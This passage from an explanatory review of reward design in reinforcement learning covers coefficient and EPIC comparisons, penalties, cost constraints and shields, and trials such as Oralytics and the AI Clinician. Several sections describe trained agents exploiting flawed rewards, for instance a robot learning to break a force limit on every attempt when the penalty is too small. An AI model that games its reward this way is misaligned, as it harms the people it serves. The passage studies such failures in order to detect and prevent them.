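| Crashes | −50 | 4th | 4th |

Four runs make six pairs. The rankings agree on five and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

The coefficient does not show how serious a disagreement is. A reward whose only mistake was ranking parking above arriving safely would also score 0.67, but the car would be useless rather than dangerous. The score also depends on which runs the person ranks. With −100 for a crash, all six pairs agree and the coefficient is 1, although the reward still makes a crash on one trip in eleven acceptable.

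Doubling every reward leaves the coefficient unchanged. Potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged if the runs start from the same situation. The person may not need to rank many runs. In the Hungry Thirsty game, scores based on 12 varied runs correlated strongly with scores based on 1,200.

### Whether the coefficient helps designers

In the 2025 user study, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the one that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93 percent with the coefficient, and 95 percent with the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Their workload ratings fell from 3.2 to about 1.9 on a seven-point scale.

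The researchers told participants that an expert had ranked the runs, but had generated the ranking themselves from the game's true objective. The coefficient therefore showed participants which reward agreed better with that objective. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes and take time to produce, and the researchers did not count that time.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*. Eleven practitioners each chose eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. One of the researchers had watched 148 pairs of video clips and picked the better landing in each, and the participants saw 15 of these pairs. All the participants could see the returns their weights gave the clips, but only six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each person's final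 reward.

| Coefficient of final reward | Landed on the pad | Saw the coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 99% | Yes |
| 0.76 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.75 | 60% | Yes |
| 0.73 | 17% | Yes |
| 0.68 | 0% | No |
| 0.64 | 99% | No |
| 0.62 | 100% | Yes |
| 0.61 | 0% | No |
| 0.42 | 0% | Yes |
| 0.41 | 0% | No |
| 0.24 | 0% | No |

On average, agents landed on the pad 63 percent of the time for people who saw the coefficient and 20 percent for those who did not. People who saw it also reported about 30 percent less workload. But the groups were tiny, and one person accounted for all the successful landings in the group that did not see it.

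The table also shows that the coefficient predicts little in the middle of its range. A reward that scored 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one that scored 0.62 always did. This may be partly because a reward can agree with a person and still be hard to learn from. The reward that scored 0.73 was extremely sparse, giving 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else.

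Muslimani and colleagues also chose the weights automatically, by maximising a smooth version of the coefficient. Agents trained with these weights landed on the pad 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the usual way of fitting preferences, but the difference could be due to chance. A designer who fits weights this way needs new rankings to test them, because the fitting has already raised the score on the old ones.

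### Comparing two rewards without training

A designer with two candidate rewards can also measure how different they are. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method for this called EPIC. It takes a broad sample of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state, and computes the reward each function assigns to them. It then removes any potential-based shaping from both sets of rewards, so functions that differ only in shaping become identical. Finally, it calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted sets and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 if the rewards rise and fall together perfectly, 1 if they are exact opposites, and about 0.32 if the correlation is 0.8. If the distance is small and the sample covers the transitions that matter, the best policy for one reward will also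 be nearly optimal for the other.

Comparing a reward function's rankings with a person's preferences can reveal faults that watching a trained policy would miss. Suppose a person prefers place A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained robot goes to A and seems to work. If someone later blocks the way to A, the robot goes to C, the person's last choice.

EPIC can test whether a reward is right only by comparing it with a correct one, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge rarely exists outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, since a result that several methods reach is more likely to be correct. However, methods that share a flaw would also produce similar rewards, even if those rewards were wrong.

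Researchers also disagree about which transitions to include. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that EPIC can include impossible transitions, such as a patient going from septic shock to full health in one step, where the rewards are often arbitrary. Gleave and colleagues allow these transitions deliberately, because they may become possible in another setting. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) proved that EPIC gives no general limit on how much worse a policy could do if trained on the wrong one of two rewards. Their own measures give one, but only for an environment whose dynamics the designer knows.

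### After training

Once a policy exists, the designer should watch its runs with the highest returns, since training pushes the policy towards runs like these. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends plotting each reward term separately, because a rising total can hide one term growing at the expense of the others. It also recommends writing simple policies by hand to test suspected loopholes. The two scripted humanoids in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* were a test of this kind.

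If a run includes bad behaviour, Knox and colleagues suggest changing the run just enough to remove it and comparing the returns of the two versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the behaviour. If the corrected version scores clearly higher, the learner has probably failed to find the better behaviour. For the robot arm that pressed on a patient with more than 3,000 newtons, the designer would recalculate the return with a gentle force and nothing else changed. A tiny difference would show that the reward barely penalises the injury.

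The designer should also compare the reward with outcome measures that are not part of it. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) automates one such comparison for tasks that end in success or failure. It flags possible hacking when the average reward is above 0.5 but the robot succeeds less than 20 percent of the time. When the average reward is below 0.1 and the robot succeeds less than 10 percent of the time, it flags the reward as possibly too weak to guide learning. The hacking rule sometimes raises false alarms. A high correlation between reward and success can also be falsely reassuring, as with Robometer and the wrong drawer.

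### Why off-policy evaluation cannot find a wrong reward

Medical researchers usually cannot watch their policy treat anyone. They can compare its recommendations with individual patients' notes, as Ji and colleagues did, but most rely on off-policy evaluation, which estimates the policy's value from past records. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(1/n) Σ wᵢGᵢ

where n is the number of patients, Gᵢ is patient i's return, and wᵢ is larger the more closely the patient's treatment matches what the new policy would have done. The designer's reward function determines every Gᵢ. If that function is wrong, even perfect records and an unlimited number of patients will only give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

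Suppose the reward for a hospital stay is 10 minus the number of days. Policy A sends patients home after 3 days, and 20 percent of them are readmitted. Policy B waits 5 days, and 5 percent are readmitted. Off-policy evaluation correctly estimates the expected reward as 7 for A and 5 for B. If patients consider readmission as bad as 20 extra days in hospital, the true values are 7 − 4 = 3 for A and 5 − 1 = 4 for B, so B is better. Using several estimators would not help, because they would all use the same reward. Zhao warns more generally that estimators can agree because they share assumptions.

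The remedy is to keep the weights wᵢ and replace the returns with another outcome. In this example, estimating the share of patients who come back would expose the problem. This works only if the outcome was recorded, and confounding and small numbers of matching patients still make the estimate less reliable.

Researchers can also compare the values an agent has learned with patients' outcomes. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* did this for an agent rewarded with +1 when a patient left intensive care alive and −1 when a patient died. With the learned values scaled from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest), the median in the last 24 hours before death was above 0.75. The values seemed to predict recovery for patients who were about to die. This suggests poor estimates more than a wrong reward, and the paper notes that an agent with inflated values could still rank treatments correctly.

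### When a penalty is worth paying

Tests will not find every fault, so designers also try to limit what a policy can do. They usually subtract a penalty for dangerous behaviour, but training will still favour that behaviour if it gains more reward elsewhere than the penalty removes.

ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for robots that work beside people, limits the force of contact with different parts of the body. Suppose the limit for a patient's arm is 150 newtons, and a care robot earns 500 points for getting the arm into a sleeve. The robot succeeds 60 percent of the time if it stays under the limit and 90 percent if it pushes harder. The designer subtracts 100 points whenever the robot exceeds the limit.

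Gentle: 0.6 × 500 = 300
Forceful: 0.9 × 500 − 100 = 350

The robot therefore learns to break the limit on every attempt. Any penalty above 150 would prevent this, but the designer needs to know the success rates to calculate that threshold, and it would double if the reward for dressing doubled.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a general formula for a sufficient penalty. It assumes that the agent loses C points at every step, for ever, once it enters an unsafe state. A safe action is then always better than an unsafe one if

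C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards per step, and H is the most steps that can pass between a fatal mistake and the unsafe state it leads to. With rewards from 0 to 10, γ at 0.99 and H at 20, C must be above 2.2. Losing 2.2 points per step forever equals losing about 220 at once, so a single penalty of 100 would not guarantee safety. The formula also assumes that each action has one certain result, which is not true of any treatment.

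*Safe Value Functions* (2021) warns that very large penalties can make an agent explore poorly, and recommends the smallest penalty that is sufficient. *CSPO* (2026) adds that very large penalties can make training noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious.

### Limits on average cost

A constraint keeps the danger out of the reward. The designer defines a separate cost and solves a different problem:

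maximise expected return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

For the care robot, the cost could be 1 for an attempt that exceeds the force limit and 0 otherwise. With d = 0.01, the robot may exceed the limit in at most one attempt in a hundred, however many points it earns for dressing the patient.

Many algorithms solve this problem with a penalty whose size they adjust during training. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the penalty grows while the policy misses its target and shrinks while the policy does better than the target. The designer has to choose how much force is acceptable, which is easier to discuss with a nurse or a regulator than how much extra force a given amount of progress in dressing would justify.

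However, pushing hard still earns more reward, so under the best policy the robot will do it as often as the limit allows, in exactly 1 percent of attempts. A designer who meant "almost never" has in effect approved one forceful push for every hundred patients.

A limit on the average can also permit a rare disaster. Suppose the cost is instead the number of newtons above the force limit, and the average must be at most 5. A robot that stays within the force limit in 999 attempts and exceeds it by 3,000 newtons in the next has an average cost of 3, so it passes, while one that exceeds the force limit by a barely noticeable 6 newtons every time fails. *SteinGate* (2026) makes the same criticism of average limits, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its own limit does not guarantee every run stays below d.

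Testing may not reveal a rare disaster. If it happens once in 1,000 attempts, a trial of 100 attempts has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. A designer would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

Some researchers instead apply the limit to the average of the worst runs, a measure called conditional value at risk. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, count a policy as safe only if its worst 10 percent of runs meet the limit on average, and use this test to identify policies that meet the ordinary limit but fail the stricter one. The robot above would fail, because its worst 100 attempts in 1,000 average 30 newtons over the limit. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) trains robots under a limit of this kind and checks the policy again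 after training. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same approach for severe side effects of medical treatment. But this measure is still an average, so if the 3,000-newton push happened once in 100,000 attempts, the worst 10 percent would average only 0.3 newtons over the limit and the robot would pass.

### Blocking single actions

A shield checks each action before the system carries it out and blocks or replaces any that break a rule. For a drug, the shield could be a pump that cannot deliver more than a set dose. If a hospital caps a vasopressor at 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, the policy cannot exceed that dose, even if doing so would earn more reward. Zhao suggests that medical systems may need both limits on individual actions and the authority of clinicians where a rare violation would be severe.

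A rule about single actions can miss harm that builds up. A shield that allows up to 500 ml of fluid every four hours would let a patient receive 15 litres in five days unless it also tracked the total. Similarly, a force shield has to slow the robot before it touches anyone, because a heavy arm cannot stop the moment its sensor reads 150 newtons.

Limits that are too tight also do harm. A robot limited to 5 newtons of force is unlikely to hurt anyone, but it cannot dress a patient. Suppose that of every 1,000 patients, a dose cap saves 5 from a fatal overdose, while 20 need a higher dose to survive. If nobody can override the cap, it causes 15 more deaths than it prevents. Letting doctors override it would help the 20 who need a higher dose, as long as the doctors recognised them in time and did not override the cap out of habit.

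### Constraints can be wrong too

Somebody has to write the constraint too, and can make the same mistakes as with a reward. A force limit doesn't restrict how long the contact lasts, and 150 newtons through a flat pad is very different from 150 newtons through a narrow edge. If the sensor is in the robot's wrist, the policy can push with the elbow and the sensor won't measure the force. A dose cap based on body weight fails when the recorded weight is wrong, and it may ignore a second drug with the same effect. Festor and colleagues' hazard rules also covered some patients whose doctors may have had good reasons to break them.

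Optimisation makes errors in a limit worse, just as it does errors in a reward. If a force of 100 newtons hurts a frail patient but the limit is 150, a policy that earns more reward by pressing harder will apply close to 150. The sprinting humanoid similarly operated close to its torque limits.

Constraints do not remove the problem of specification, but they make part of it easier. A designer who writes a limit has to decide what is unacceptable, but not how many times a robot must dress someone successfully to make up for one bruise. Experts have often already written such limits for machines and drugs in general, and others have had years to find faults in them. A mistake in the reward also does less damage when a sound limit restricts what the policy can do to the patient.

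Constraints don't help with a harm that nobody thought of, because designers can leave it out of a constraint as easily as out of a reward. For harms people can name, a designer can test a cost function in the same way as a reward function, by imagining pairs of runs and checking that it assigns a higher cost to the more dangerous one. A slow push with a robot's elbow would be a good run to include.

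## How much of the barrier to deployment is the reward

A designer who tests a reward thoroughly and adds sound limits may still be unable to deploy the resulting policy. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* names nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside research, including a poorly specified reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022) lists the other eight: scarce data from the real system, delays, large numbers of possible states and actions, safety constraints, conditions that change or are only partly visible to the agent, the need to act in real time, learning from fixed records, and policies that people cannot interpret.

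Even with a perfect reward, a robot would still need a great deal of practice. The simulated Lego arm took up to 10 million steps to learn with its final reward, which is about 67,000 attempts, or nearly six days without a pause on a single real arm. The robot would also have to practise without hurting anyone or breaking itself. A simulator avoids both problems if its physics is close enough to reality, but for many systems no simulator exists and building one can be extremely difficult.

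In medicine, a perfect reward would not remove the confounding from hospital records or increase the number of past patients whose treatment matched a new policy. Somebody would still have to test the policy in a trial, and doctors would have to be willing to follow its recommendations.

The obstacles to deployment affect each other, so the reward can't be counted as a ninth of the problem. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) treated the nine obstacles as independent and studied how each affects learning algorithms. In practice, a good reward reduces the rounds of retraining, and so the data needed, while having plenty of data lets a designer use a sparse reward that is closer to the true objective.

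### Robots that have left the simulator

Walking and running robots have come furthest among the robots discussed so far. Their rewards leave out some of what people want from a walking machine, but they were good enough because anyone can see whether a robot has fallen over, and a speed sensor shows whether it is moving at the commanded speed.

The reward was one difficulty among others. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz needed a better model of their robot's motors, while Huang and colleagues had to change the reward before their humanoid could take a bend at speed. Both teams could easily retrain in simulation.

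Running also looks easy to specify partly because the humanoid's operators have to keep it away from people. A robot that did errands on a crowded pavement would need a much better specification of acceptable behaviour, even if its legs moved in the same way.

The evidence that the reward limits progress is more direct for robot arms. In the *RoboReward* experiments, a real robot learned best with rewards from people. The hardware was the same, so the quality of the reward probably made the difference. Success detectors do badly on assembly tasks. A factory could get round this with a sensor that registers a correct fit, but no equivalent sensor exists for checking that a kitchen is tidy.

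These are trials on hardware, which is a lower standard than daily service. The best robot in the trials by Torne and colleagues succeeded in 70 percent of its attempts to plate toast, which is a good experimental result but too unreliable for a restaurant.

### Many medical policies and few trials

The review by Zhao, from September 2026, sorts medical work by the kind of evidence behind it. Its "evidence ladder" has six rungs:

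| Rung | Question |
|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem as written match the clinical decision? |
| Identification | Can past records support the comparison? |
| Estimation | Does the policy seem to improve outcomes? |
| Stress testing | Does the result survive plausible changes? |
| Prospective study | Does the policy help when people use it? |
| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? |

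The choice of reward belongs mainly to the first rung, but a mistake there affects every rung above it. Zhao finds the field "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Intensive care studies commonly train policies on one or two databases and compare estimated returns. Studies of phone messages more often assign the messages at random, but they tend to measure an immediate response, such as a walk, rather than lasting health. Studies of hospital operations use detailed simulators that may leave out how staff would react.

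Zhao did not count the studies on each rung, so the review cannot show how wide the gap is. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) had already made the same complaint. It reviewed 21 papers from the previous decade, 16 of them about drug doses, and concluded that researchers still had to validate the method in real clinical settings. One of the 21 estimated that 90-day mortality among sepsis patients would fall from 31 to 24.7 percent if doctors kept blood sugar in the range its policy recommended. It used the same survival reward as the AI Clinician, which is about as simple as a medical reward can be, but a simple reward was not enough to get the policy past an estimate from records.

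*Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025) surveys 246 articles and lists reward design first among the technical challenges. The same list includes policies that fail to carry over to other hospitals, connections to electronic records, and legal responsibility for a system's advice. The paper also mentions privacy rules and the opacity of many models. Such lists show that researchers regard the reward as a serious problem, but not how serious it is compared with the others.

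Some medical systems have reached the fifth rung, including the phone-based HeartSteps, MiWaves and Oralytics. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) describes how HeartSteps decides five times a day whether to suggest physical activity, while MiWaves is meant to help young adults use less cannabis. Other researchers have run trials on pain management and on taking medicines as prescribed. Learning systems have also been tested for drug treatment. Zhao cites a 2014 study in which one controlled the anaesthetic propofol in human volunteers.

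### A reward for brushing teeth

Oralytics is an app for people at risk of dental disease, and its designers have published an unusually full account of its reward. The app works with an electric toothbrush that records each brushing session. Twice a day, an algorithm decides whether to send a message encouraging the person to brush well.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, defined the reward as

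R = min(B − P, 180) − C

B is the number of seconds spent brushing, P is the number of those seconds spent pressing too hard, and C is a penalty for burdening the person with messages. Dentists recommend 120 seconds. The cap of 180 stops the algorithm from earning more by encouraging people to brush for too long. The team also considered including evenness of coverage in the reward, but the toothbrush recorded it in only about 82 percent of sessions in a pilot study, so they left it out.

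The reward includes a cost term to account for later harm that the learning algorithm would otherwise ignore. Each person would provide data from only 140 decisions, too little to learn how today's message affects next week's behaviour. The team therefore chose a contextual bandit, a simple kind of reinforcement learning that considers only the immediate reward in each situation. Without the cost term, nothing would stop it from sending a message that helps a little today but makes the person more likely to ignore the app later.

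Experts on the team set the thresholds. The table shows the penalty for sending one more message under the weights the team planned to use. Both averages cover the past week and give more weight to recent days.

| Recent brushing score | Share of recent decisions that sent a message | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any | Up to 50% | 0 |
| Up to 111 seconds | 50–80% | 0 |
| Above 111 seconds | 50–80% | 100 |
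| Up to 111 seconds | Above 80% | 100 |
| Above 111 seconds | Above 80% | 200 |

These penalties are close to bans. A person who scores 111 on average can gain at most 69 seconds before reaching the cap, so a message with a penalty of 100 is not worth sending. A penalty of 200 is more than the reward any session can produce. But the algorithm fits a fairly simple formula to the reward, so it would follow these bans only loosely.

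Trella and colleagues chose the weights by simulation. They built artificial users from the records of 13 people in an earlier study, then simulated trials with 72 users under three assumptions about how quickly people tire of messages. They judged each pair of weights by brushing alone, leaving out the cost term, for both the average user and those who brushed worst. Booth and colleagues recommend separating the reward that defines success from the one that helps the algorithm learn, as Trella and colleagues did.

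In every simulated setting, brushing was worst when the reward included no penalty. This is weaker evidence for the penalty than it seems. Nobody in the earlier study had received messages, so the team had to invent how people would respond, and they made the simulated users lose interest at exactly the thresholds that trigger the penalty. The team could use the simulation to work out how large the penalty should be if the experts were right about burden, but not to test that assumption. They planned to set both weights to 100 and reconsider them as more data arrived.

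### What happened in the trial

The trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles, each taking part for 70 days. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* that the algorithm pooled all patients' data and updated once a week. It used the time of day, recent brushing, recent messages and whether the patient had opened the app the day before.

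Much of the trouble came from ordinary software faults. The team could not use seven people's data because the system had saved it incorrectly. The algorithm's server went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 and then 24 people, whose phones used a message schedule stored earlier. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) adds that some participants received blank schedules because another part of the system did not wait for the full ones. In the MiWaves trial, a mix-up over who was still enrolled gave one participant the decision meant for another. Participants got a wrong message, or none, for a day, but the same mistake with a vasopressor could kill someone.

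The algorithm did learn something. To check whether what looked like learning was due to chance, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, with messages set to have no effect in that situation, and compared the results with the real trial. They highlight three of the 16.

| Situation | What the algorithm concluded | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Evening, brushing about 28 seconds, few recent messages, app not opened | A message helps | Unlikely |
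| Morning, brushing about 100 seconds, more messages, app opened | A message does not help | Unlikely |
| Morning, brushing about 28 seconds, more messages, app not opened | A message helps | Likely |

The algorithm learned from the reward that included the burden penalty, so what it learned about the second situation may reflect that penalty as well as how people brushed.

None of this shows that the app improved anyone's teeth. Trella and colleagues left the main health analysis for later work. Every participant had the app, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), so there was no comparison group without it. The trial could still test the effect of individual messages because each decision to send one was partly random, a design called a micro-randomised trial.

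*Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis of 69 of the participants, found a problem that no change to the reward would have solved. The app timed its messages by the usual brushing times that participants gave at the start, and it never updated those times. Of the 3,319 half-days with a message, 1,511 had no brushing at all. In 47.6 percent of the rest, or about 860, the participant brushed before the message arrived. Fewer than a third of the messages therefore came before any brushing they could have improved.

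The same figures show why random assignment is valuable. People brushed in about 54 percent of the half-days with a message and 57 percent of those without. The algorithm could favour people who had been brushing badly, much as doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, so the difference doesn't mean that messages put people off. The researchers can correct for this because they know the probability with which the algorithm sent each message. Nobody recorded such probabilities for the doctors' decisions in the sepsis databases.

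In the follow-up trial, which is still running, the system decides at random, with even odds, whether to send a message. It adapts only the timing, by predicting when each person will brush. Neither step uses a reward. Among the first 20 people to finish, the new times fell within the three hours before brushing in 58.8 percent of cases, compared with 48.8 percent for the times people had provided themselves. The comparison may slightly overstate the new method's advantage, since a message at the new time could have prompted the brushing.

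### What doctors did with the AI Clinician's advice

Doctors must first be persuaded to act on the AI Clinician's recommendations. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, rebuilt the system on newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians. Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real past patients, the first without advice and the other three with it.

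Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Twelve adapted it, for example by accepting the fluid but not the vasopressor, or by delaying one of the drugs. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two relied on at least part of the advice every time. The clinicians' choices matched the advice in 42 percent of decisions when they saw it and 33 percent when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made the advice seem more useful but did not lead clinicians to follow it more often.

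The researchers deliberately picked cases in which the system disagreed with usual practice, so these rates are a poor guide to an ordinary day. The clinicians' reasons are more informative. Eleven wanted to examine the patient first, for instance by raising the legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. Eight expected the system to follow the treatment guidelines. Some found four hours too long to commit to a risky treatment. One compared a suggested dose of 75 ml of fluid to "sprinkling water on her". Several wanted evidence from a trial before they would trust the system.

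None of these is an objection to rewarding survival. The first, that the doctors valued finding things out, does not require adding points for information, because a reward for survival already makes information worth having whenever it leads to better treatment later. The AI Clinician could not make use of this because of faults in how the problem was described. Its states contain no leg raise or ultrasound, and its four-hour steps are too long for giving some fluid and checking the response an hour later.

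Some of the doctors' concerns do point to the reward. One complained of colleagues who gave so much fluid that patients swelled up "like the Michelin man". A reward for survival alone penalizes swelling only if the swelling changes whether the patient lives.

Clinicians want a trial to show that the advice works before they follow it, but a trial can show little unless they follow it. Suppose that following the advice in full would cut deaths from 20 to 15 percent. If doctors' agreement with the advice rises only from 33 to 42 percent when they see it, the advice changes 9 of the 67 decisions in every 100 on which they would otherwise have differed from it. If the benefit shrinks in proportion, deaths fall by about 0.7 percentage points. A trial with an 80 percent chance of detecting the full benefit needs about 900 patients in each group, while one with the same chance of detecting the smaller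 benefit needs about 55,000. A flawless reward would not change that calculation unless it also made doctors more likely to follow the advice.

### Easy goals or low stakes

If the reward were the main barrier, systems with goals that are easy to state should reach real use first, whereas if stakes and data were the main barrier, the first should be systems that can fail often without serious consequences. Systems with one of these traits usually have the other, so it is hard to tell from the order of deployment which barrier matters more.

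| Task | Is the goal easy to state and check? | Cost of a bad decision | New data | Tried on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, away from people | Mostly | A damaged robot | Cheap in simulation | Real robots |
| Handling household objects | Partly | Usually a mess | Slow | Real robots |
| Messages about brushing | Brushing yes, burden no | An annoyed patient | Cheap | 79 patients |
| Anaesthetic dose | Mostly | Possible death | Expensive | Volunteers |
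| Sepsis drugs | Survival yes, recovery no | Possible death | Very expensive | Past records |

Sepsis treatment is the best evidence that the stakes and the data limit deployment. Survival is easy to record and nearly everyone wants it, yet policies trained on it have been studied only on past patient records. Oralytics supports the same conclusion. Its designers had to guess how much a message annoys people, and they could test the guess on patients because a wrong one would do little harm. Zhao likewise allows cautious learning during deployment for low-risk messages, but asks for prior evidence and close supervision when the action is a drug.

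Household robots are evidence that the reward is a barrier to deployment. Dropping toast does almost no harm and a robot can try again all day, but progress still depends on a person or system that can tell a good attempt from a bad one. Anaesthesia is weaker evidence for the same view. It is as dangerous as sepsis treatment, but keeping a patient at a chosen depth of unconsciousness is a much narrower aim than recovery. However, doctors can also see the effect within minutes, so the quick feedback may have mattered more than the clear goal.

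The sepsis evidence can also be read as showing that a shortage of data causes some of the bad rewards. Survival is a simple reward but a very sparse one, and researchers add SOFA, lactate and predicted risk because they cannot get enough patients to learn from deaths alone. With millions of safe trials, they might not need those proxies. Counting the data shortage and the bad rewards as separate obstacles hides this connection.

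To separate the effect of the reward from that of other barriers, researchers would have to change the reward and keep everything else the same. The *RoboReward* comparison did this for a robot. Researchers could do the same in Oralytics at little risk to patients, by randomly assigning them to algorithms with and without the penalty for burdening users, then comparing how well they brush and how many stop using the app.
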